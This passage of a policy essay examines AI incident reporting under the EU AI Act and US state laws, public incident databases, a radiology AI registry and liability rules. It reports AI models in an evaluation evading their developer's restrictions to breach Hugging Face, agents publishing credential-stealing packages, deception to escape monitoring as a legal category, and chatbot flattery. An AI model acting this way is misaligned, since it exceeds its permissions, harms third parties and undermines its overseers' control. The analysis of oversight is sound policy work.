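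The amendments also changed where some reports go. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. These providers send their incident reports to the AI Office, which forwards them to the authority in the provider's country. Deployers outside the provider's group stay under their own national authority. If a Portuguese employer has trouble with one of these systems from a company based in Ireland, the employer's notice goes to the Portuguese authority and the company's report goes to the AI Office and then the Irish authority, so officials will have to match the two.

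### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of Chapter III of the Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Chapter III contains the definition of a high-risk system and the duties of deployers in Article 26. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products.

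Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the EU did not postpone them. This has caused confusion about whether providers already have to monitor and report. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 took effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells firms that the duty to report serious incidents starts in December 2027 or August 2028.

The website is right about the formal date, but the bank is probably right about what firms have to do. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also limits the Act's reach, covering a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the Chapter III rules start. Every system on sale today is therefore outside Articles 72 and 73 for now, whatever their formal start date.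 A court could read the provisions differently, but a provider that isn't monitoring its CV tool in December 2026 doesn't seem to be breaking either article.

Under Article 111, a CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its provider did not significantly change its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many such tools run on general-purpose models that developers replace every few months. The Regulation does not settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, and the answer could determine how many older tools anyone has to monitor.

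Providers also lack final guidance. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. The template will be voluntary, whereas the original Act would have made it binding. The Act also required guidance on incident reports by August 2025, and the Commission issued a draft for consultation that September.

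### What small firms are spared

Most of the relief in the Act reduces paperwork for small providers. They can fill in a simplified form for their technical documentation and run a simpler quality management system. The 2026 amendments extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees and meet certain financial limits. According to White & Case, the simplified route leaves many substantive requirements in place.

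Small deployers get less relief, so the eight-person agency must still monitor its CV tool and tell the provider about an incident. But it has more time to prepare and a weaker duty to train its staff, since it must now support their understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission must also give particular attention to small firms when it writes guidelines on deployers' duties.

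Maximum fines are also lower for small firms. A large company that neglects its duties as a deployer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so an agency with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, though even that might force it to close.

### Reports from developers of the most capable models

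Article 55 already applies, and it is not limited to high-risk uses. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's reporting deadlines: 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health (including mental health), rights, property or the environment.

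A developer that signs the Code must then update its report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It has to analyse the root cause and describe the outputs that contributed to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any related patterns it has noticed, including near misses. It must keep its records for at least five years. As with drug reports to the FDA, reporting is not an admission of fault.

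This duty could cover many cases that the high-risk rules leave out. If a support chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk and its advice leads to a serious injury, the model's developer may have to report the injury, even though the chatbot is not high-risk. But the developer can only report injuries it knows about, and Article 55 does not require deployers to inform the developer.

### State laws in the US

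California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than a set amount of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
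- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California gives the developer 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the New York law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A company that operates in all three states can therefore apply one test, but any gap in the definition exists in all three.

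Incident reports under California's SB 53 can be very short, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticises in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. A developer need only say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model, and add a "short and plain" summary. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office also can't pass a report to other developers whose models might have the same fault, and the public sees only combined figures once a year. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires the developer to explain what went wrong.

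None of these three laws gives deployers any duties. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. A deployer that found its system had discriminated would have had to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days. Firms with fewer than 50 employees that met certain conditions would have been exempt from risk management programmes and impact assessments, but not from the notification duty. This is a sensible way to lighten the burden, because the exempted tasks need specialists, while notification takes only a letter. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 to reconsider it, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for other states than as a guide to what Colorado requires now.

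### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were running in an internal evaluation, not a deployed product. OpenAI released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun, and never intended to release the other. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

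The incident tests only developers' duties. In one way it was an easy test, because a second company had noticed the harm and made it public. Even so, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Arnold and Llerena explain why. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or simply used every means available. The evaluation was probably not designed to provoke this behaviour, which would favour reporting. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which was the hardest condition to meet. Investigators would need details of the incident to judge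 any of this, and a report is supposed to supply them. If a law requires developers to settle such questions before they report, incidents that nobody yet understands will go unreported.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but it is unclear whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) find that only one part of the Act's definition of a serious incident, "serious harm to property", could apply. Lawyers generally take that to mean physical property, and the breach damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither is binding.

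The Act applies to models on the EU market, but one of the models in the incident was purely internal. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and that OpenAI then had to include what it knew about the internal model. The duty might not apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models.

OpenAI's other incidents show that reporting depends heavily on how the company interprets the law. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report that to the AI Office, and it hasn't disclosed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. So the EU learned about the Hugging Face incident partly because its rules are broader than California's, and partly because OpenAI chose to interpret them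 broadly in that case.

### Proposals for better reporting

In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation, published seven proposals for US states and the EU:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
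5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan corrections, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Experience with medical devices supports the first proposal. In the FDA's trial with 23 hospitals and nursing homes, the law didn't clearly require most of the reports that nurses rated as urgent. That experience also suggests a danger, since the FDA received far more malfunction reports than its analysts read. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that a wider duty may burden both companies and authorities. As a compromise, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report the most severe incidents immediately and the rest in periodic batches.

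LawAI recommends defining reportable incidents by events that anyone can observe, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California may act on some of these recommendations, because an executive order has directed state officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

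Under these proposals, regulators would learn much more about what happens inside a few large companies. The bicycle firm's customers would benefit little, because a developer could investigate every incident it knew about and still miss their injuries.

### Whether recorded incidents show the duties at work

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in real cases in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and removed those from before 2020, along with scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that had little to do with monitoring, which left 480 incidents. They then used a program to search the reports for keywords suggesting that someone had done what the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law or a voluntary NIST framework calls for.

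The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1% of the incidents. Of the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. But 57.5% of all the incidents led to a recall, suspension or removal, usually after the harm had occurred and outsiders had pressured the company. Companies seem much more willing to withdraw a system after people complain than to look for the harm themselves.

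The figures don't measure how many companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 were not in force when these incidents happened, and many of the systems would not have been high-risk or on the EU market. The records are mostly news stories, and a journalist may not know that a company monitored its product or sent a confidential report. The researchers also hadn't compared their program's coding with legal experts' judgement.

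Mumtaz and colleagues found that only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%, came to light through the organisation's own monitoring. Of those 24, 87.5% fully or partly met the test for Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. They suggest that internal monitoring may lead to better compliance, but their test for Article 72 took into account how an incident was detected, so the comparison is partly circular. The 5% figure is more useful, although it is probably too low as an estimate for all incidents, because a fault that a company finds and quietly corrects is unlikely to appear in the database.

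### One dangerous answer under each law

Suppose the bicycle firm's chatbot tells a customer to keep charging a swollen battery. The battery catches fire that night, and the customer spends two weeks in hospital with burns. A relative phones the firm and reads out the chatbot's answer. The table shows who would have a duty to act, depending on where the firm sold its bicycles.

| Law | Who must notice | Who must tell whom |
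|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Nobody, because customer service is not on the list | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer, if the model has systemic risk | The developer must tell the AI Office, within 15 days under the Code |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Nobody, because the injury fits none of the four categories | Nobody |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Nobody, because the chatbot made no important decision about the customer | Nobody |

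Article 55 offers the only route to a regulator, but the developer would probably never use it, since the developer may not have the transcript or know about the injury. The firm has the transcript and knows about the fire, but the AI Act does not require it to tell any authority, the developer or the software company that built the chatbot, so it could simply correct its system prompt the same afternoon and comply fully with the Act.

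More victims would make little difference in the US. Even if the same fault burned 60 customers of different firms, SB 53 would not apply, because its threshold of 50 victims must be met in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Product-safety law may require the firm or the battery's manufacturer to report the fire. That report would go to officials who deal with batteries, and it might not mention the chatbot. Even if it did, those officials would have no obvious reason to send it to the AI Office or to ask whether other shops' chatbots were giving the same advice.

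## Shared records of AI harm

Even if no law requires anyone to report the customer's burns, other shops may still hear of the case from the news. Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collect such stories. US radiologists instead have a registry to which hospitals send the output of their imaging AI.

### Databases built from the news

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mostly news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Editors then decide which submissions describe an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the spring of 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 84% came from 123 named people, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group reads.

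The OECD uses software instead. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards that spring, but some are duplicates. The software processes four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week after the first may create a second entry for the same event. The monitor also contains "composite" stories, which describe a trend or a general danger rather than one event.

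A case must pass six filters to get into either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, keep a record and tell someone who publishes it. The database then has to pick up the story, and the story has to fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, only 1 in 64 would get in. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking answer from an American chatbot to have a good chance of getting in if it goes viral. They expect the databases to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant there can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone recognises the pattern.

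*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI Incident Database against a better record, California's reports of self-driving car collisions. Companies testing these cars in the state must report every collision within ten days. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents was almost unrelated to the state's count of collisions, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes Teslas with a human driver in charge and a few cars in other states.

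Reading the stories worked better than counting them. The researchers could tell from the articles when the self-driving companies Waymo and Cruise started operating in California and when Cruise stopped, which helped explain changes in the number of collisions. The test favors people who already know an industry's history, but it suggests that the databases are more useful as collections of cases than as statistics.

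### Counting chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure a harm that the news covers badly. Their method starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, what counts as harm and over what period. They asked in how many conversations a year a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They then estimated harm and exposure separately for 2024 and 2025. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, the average conversation has become safer, even if total harm has risen.

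A language model first searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers, and three were composite stories.

One entry can describe many harms, so the model also estimated how many harms each entry described. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries account for almost the whole increase. One covered chatbot personas that seemed to promote suicide and other harms. The other was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, which measures exposure, not harm as the study defines it.

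The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Since neither database could support an estimate, the researchers built one from other figures, in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US use any chatbot in a given week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users who are in the US and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The result was 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
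2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people have a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, the share OpenAI had reported for explicit signs of suicidal planning. That gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% after that, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. That gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

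Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for errors in their estimates, they put the probability of this pattern at 59% and the probability that conversations had become more dangerous at 10%. In the remaining cases, the trends were too weak to classify.

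Yearly totals don't show how quickly the number of bad conversations changed. The study's assumptions imply about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. If use grew steadily during 2025, the number would have been nearly 150,000 a week in July, just before the safer models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

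Every step of the estimate depends on data from OpenAI. The rates of bad responses come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations, which would make the estimate of millions of bad conversations too high as well. The 0.15% is a single figure from October 2025, which the researchers applied to two years and to every company's chatbot. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. The 0.15% figure may be least accurate for companion apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers.

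If OpenAI had published nothing, outsiders would have had little more than the 2 and 12 database entries. If it changes its definition of suicidal planning, they won't be able to compare next year's figures with this year's. Publishing its figures also helped to inflate the assessed harm for 2025, while companies that didn't publish theirs added nothing. Anyone who ranks developers by their entries in a public database will therefore tend to punish the ones that disclose most.

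### A registry that hospitals supply

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, runs Assess-AI, which it described at launch as the world's first AI quality registry (ACR, 2024). Hospitals and imaging centres send it data on every case their AI handles, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It sends the registry the AI's result, the radiologist's written report, the patient's age and sex, and scan details such as the type of scanner. A language model reads the report and answers a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry compares that answer with the AI's result and tells the hospital how often the two agree, along with the national rate and the rate for similar facilities. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the only protected health information a site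 must send is the date of the scan. Staff can check the data before it leaves the hospital.

If the AI and the radiologist disagree, staff can open the scan on the hospital's own computers and find out which was right. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) explains that the registry also records the version of each AI model and converts different vendors' results into a common form. A hospital whose agreement rate drops can then check whether the drop began with a new model or a new scanner.

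Agreement does not prove accuracy, though. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, the registry counts the case as agreement. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may follow it, which would raise the agreement rate without improving accuracy. The registry does not collect patient outcomes, which Michigan used to expose the weakness of its sepsis model.

An organisation new to the ACR's registries pays $500 to join, plus a participation fee of $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and up to five locations, or $12,500 for one with more than 55 of each. The published schedule doesn't show how often members pay the participation fee. By comparison, Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours, which would have cost $5,750 even at $50 an hour. But a member still has to install the software and investigate disagreements. Coombs and colleagues expect this work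 to be heaviest at the start and after changes to a scanner or model.

Few organisations seem to have completed that process. Four health systems were fully live on the registry and dozens more were signing contracts or setting up, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The registry started slowly despite unusual advantages. Thousands of imaging facilities already sent data to the ACR's other registries, and many had the necessary software.

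By May 2026 the registry covered twelve uses of imaging AI, including detecting collapsed lungs and spinal fractures and estimating bone age (ACR, 2026). The college has published a technical account of how the registry works, but its announcements do not mention any faults the registry has found. Coombs and colleagues describe a scanner upgrade that lowers an AI model's agreement rate, but the case is hypothetical. The national dashboard also combines all vendors' products, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so one poor product could go unnoticed among several good ones.

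Most of these tools answer one narrow question per scan, so they are much easier to compare than chatbots. ACR's *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* mentions research on extending the registry to models that draft whole radiology reports. Such an extension would better test whether the approach can work for general-purpose AI.

### Reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting channels for anyone who believes an AI system has treated them badly. Each channel would cover one system, group similar reports over time and lead to action when a pattern appears. The developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outsider such as a charity could run it.

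A news database mixes events involving every kind of AI. One entry, about police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software, describes a decision by the police and gives little information about how the software performs. The proposal gives a hypothetical example of a reporting channel, in which a charity collects complaints from people who applied to one bank for a loan. A single refusal wouldn't show a pattern, but many complaints could suggest that the bank's algorithm turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. The charity would also need to know how many people in each group had applied.

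Dai and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI. People complain on social media instead, as they did about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. The paper largely credits those posts with alerting OpenAI. But flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so examples spread quickly. Few people would share a screenshot of a duller error, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong charger.

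A reporting channel for chatbots would also have to identify the model. A customer of the bicycle firm knows the firm's name but not whose model it rents, so complaints about the same model fault at 20 firms would look like 20 separate problems. A "report a problem" button could solve this by automatically attaching the model version and the conversation, with the customer's consent.

In 2025 developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. One company's discovery can prompt others to search their own records, as happened after the Hugging Face breach. But the agreement concerns severe threats, so it is unlikely to cover bad advice about batteries, and the shops that rent the models are not members of the forum.

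### Keeping lessons separate from punishment

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. In eight of them, people can report through systems other than independent databases. Wei and Heim consider the existing AI incident databases a good first step but find that they lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details investigators need to learn from a case.

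Wei and Heim's framework describes a reporting system by its purpose, who sends and receives reports, what kinds of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is voluntary, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens after a report. The purpose affects most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both. If reporting is voluntary and the agency receiving the reports can fine the sender, people who made a mistake will keep quiet. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for people in the industry and another that lets the public prompt a regulator to audit a company.

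In a confidential reporting system, the operator knows the bicycle firm's name but doesn't pass it on. The operator can then ask the firm for the system prompt and tell it what caused the fault, which would be impossible if the firm reported anonymously. The FDA's MedSun network for medical devices works roughly this way. A confidential channel would suit near misses, while a legal duty to report could still cover deaths and serious injuries.

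The ACR may soon face this conflict. In December 2026 it announced an accreditation programme for facilities that use imaging AI, which will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will assess whether facilities monitor their AI continuously, which should encourage them to join the registry. But a hospital that suspects it could lose its accreditation over poor registry results has a reason to stay out or send only its best cases. The ACR could reduce that risk by judging whether a hospital monitors its AI and responds to problems, rather than how often the AI agrees with its radiologists.

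Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. The 91% rate is far higher than the 6% of drug reactions reported in the median study, probably in part because a bird strike is obvious and several people may notice it. The equivalent for chatbots would be to collect and match reports from the customer, the shop, the fire service and the hospital.

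Some of those reports could go to existing regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system for AI harms and argues that existing agencies could act on some of the risks it reveals without new AI-specific powers. For the burned customer, that might mean sending the chatbot's advice to the officials who already investigate battery fires.

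### A network that searches AI logs

Reports depend on somebody noticing a harm, so a pool also needs a way to search records. Suppose the 200 shops that use the same model joined a network like Sentinel, in which each member keeps its own records and shares only totals. After one customer reports being told to keep charging a swollen battery, the network's operator could ask every shop to count the conversations in which each version of the model gave that advice.

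In this invented example, each shop has 60 conversations a month about battery problems, and a third of the shops use each of the model's three versions. Only version C has the fault, which appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations of all kinds. Each shop's software runs the same automated checker, which catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Model version | Conversations about batteries | Dangerous answers | Conversations flagged |
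|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 4,000 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 4,000 | 20 | 58 |

The operator sees only the second and last columns. A count of 58 against 40 suggests a problem but could be chance, so the operator asks the roughly 67 shops that use version C to read their flagged conversations. Most would have to read one transcript or none. Together they would find about 18 dangerous answers without any customer's words leaving a shop.

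To do this, the network would need the parts listed below. Radiology is the most useful comparison because it already has most of them. For instance, ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) sets out how sites must format AI results and reports.

| Part | In radiology | For chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Common log format | The ACR publishes one | No regulator requires one for customer service |
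| Model identifiers | The registry tracks versions | Developers name their versions, but a shop may not know what its software supplier has added |
| Shared definitions of harm | A fixed question for each use | Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to write the questions, but nobody has agreed on a set |
| Links to outcomes | The radiologist's report, but not the patient's later health | Rare |
| Queries that run locally | The ACR's software can run them at each site | Possible, but small shops would need a supplier to install the software |
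| Trusted operator | The ACR | None |

The links to outcomes would be the hardest part to supply. A shop could connect a conversation with a later warranty claim for a burnt battery, because it knows who the customer is. A bank could do the same with missed payments. But when someone asks a general chatbot about a headache, no record connects the answer with a hospital visit two days later, so for such uses the network could count bad answers but not the injuries that result.

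### Trade secrets, privacy and mixed data

Companies could object that a network would expose their secrets. A shop may not want competitors to see its system prompt or learn how many customers it has, and a developer may not want its model's failure rate published. Local queries largely address the shop's concern, since prompts and transcripts stay with the shop. They don't address the developer's concern, because a comparison between models is useful only if it identifies them. The drug databases let anyone look up the reports on a named product, so pooling doesn't normally require keeping a product's possible harms secret. A network could give the developer and its customers the results for each version immediately and publish them after the developer has had time to respond.

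Privacy is harder to protect in conversations than in scans. A hospital can remove a patient's name before it sends data to the registry, but a customer's own words may identify them. Totals can also point to a person, for example when a village shop reports one conversation about a suicide attempt. Cryptographic methods can add up the shops' counts without revealing any single shop's number. But the operator could not then see that three complaints about a charger all came from one shop with an outdated manual, so that shop would still have to find the fault itself.

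Mixed data could also be misleading. The shops write different prompts and sell different batteries, and one shop's customers may ask about swelling more often than another's. If the shops with version C also sell the cheapest batteries, version C will look worse than it is. Analysts can compare shops that sell similar products, as Sentinel's analysts compare similar patients, but only if the logs include what each shop sells. Shops that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest, which would make the model look safer than it is.

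The ACR limits this problem by asking one narrow question about each kind of scan. A chatbot network could start the same way, with perhaps a dozen questions about dangers such as gas leaks, overdoses and batteries. Those questions would cover only dangers somebody had already thought of. The network would have to learn about new dangers from people's reports, and could then measure how common each one is.

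## Arguments about who should do the work and who should pay

No organisation yet runs a network that searches chatbot logs, and somebody would have to pay for one. Arguments about who should monitor AI often rely on an idea from accident law. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense, because that party would then have a reason to prevent the next one.

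*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) applies Calabresi's test to AI. Courts would ask whether the developer or the user was better placed to prevent a harm, so they wouldn't need to trace every output to one or the other. But judges can apply the same test and still disagree about the answer, as the US Supreme Court justices did in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The case concerned equipment such as pumps, which manufacturers had sold without asbestos and which later received asbestos parts. Six justices held that the equipment makers had a duty to warn of the danger, because they would often be better placed to do so than the makers of the parts. The three dissenters thought the parts makers understood the risk best.

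Often several parties could each reduce the same harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that would lose nothing from the harm will probably do too little to prevent it. In the case of the leaking boiler, the developer could have trained its model to treat a headache near a boiler as an emergency, and the letting agency could have exempted questions about gas appliances from its instruction to keep answers short.

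### The case for the developer

The argument for making developers do the monitoring has four premises:

1. The developer sees more use of its model than anyone else.
2. It can correct every copy that it hosts.
3. It can spread the cost over all its customers.
4. Whoever can find and correct a harm most cheaply should do so.

Many AI experts hold a similar view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

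The experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same ratings for most of them. The experts rated deployers moderately to highly responsible for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

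These ratings are only indirect evidence about monitoring. They concern responsibility for "addressing" risks as broad as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, and the study's definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is more likely to deploy general-purpose AI than to develop it, paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

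The premise that the developer sees the most use is true for many models, but the developer may not keep business customers' conversations and rarely learns what happened afterwards. The premise about correction is stronger. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are easier to control in the model than by asking every firm that builds on it to add overlapping safeguards. But correcting the model would not change copies that people run on their own machines, or replace the bicycle firm's outdated manual.

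Large developers can spread the cost of monitoring over many users. A programme as expensive as the Sentinel contract, about $21 million a year, would cost roughly 2 cents a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. A developer with a thousandth as many users would pay $21 per user for the same programme. Either could pass the cost on in its prices.

Even if the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, it may not do the work. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer which slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to society. Only liability or regulation would reliably change these incentives.

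### What a drug maker owes after approval

US courts have decided a similar question for drugs. In 2000 a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, Wyeth's nausea drug. The drug entered an artery, and she developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The label warned of this danger but didn't tell clinicians to use a drip, which would have been safer. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for a label the FDA had approved.

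In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label for as long as the drug is on the market, and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after such injections, a pattern that a single clinic might never see. The clinic also paid Levine, in an earlier settlement.

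Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because federal rules required them to copy the original label. In both cases, liability depended on whether the company could change the warning. By that reasoning, a developer that learns of the swollen-battery fault should correct its model or warn its customers. Sharkey argues that a drug maker with new evidence of risk should have to take it to the FDA or face lawsuits, and sees this as a useful pattern for AI.

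The comparison with Wyeth works less well if the deployer has modified the model. A pharmacist hands over the drug unchanged, but a deployer may fine-tune the model (train it further on the deployer's own data), and the developer's tests and warnings then describe a different product from the one in use.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer, whoever modified it would be liable. If the original gives it too, the original developer would be liable, and if the modification makes an existing fault worse, both could be liable. They also consider a model that relies on outdated maintenance documents, and conclude that its developer would not be liable. That case is much like the bicycle firm's chatbot with its old manual.

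The comparison would take little work for the swollen-battery fault. The fault appears in 1 in 10,000 of the firm's conversations, but only 2% of all its conversations are about battery problems, so it affects about 1 in 200 of the relevant ones. If the original model had the fault at the same rate, a script that asked it 600 such questions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, by the rule of three. But the test requires access to the original model, and developers withdraw old versions. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified models.

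The method would also be unfair in the boiler case. The original model might handle the headache well until the agency told it to be brief. The agency would then be at fault under this method, although a better model might have given a short answer that mentioned carbon monoxide.

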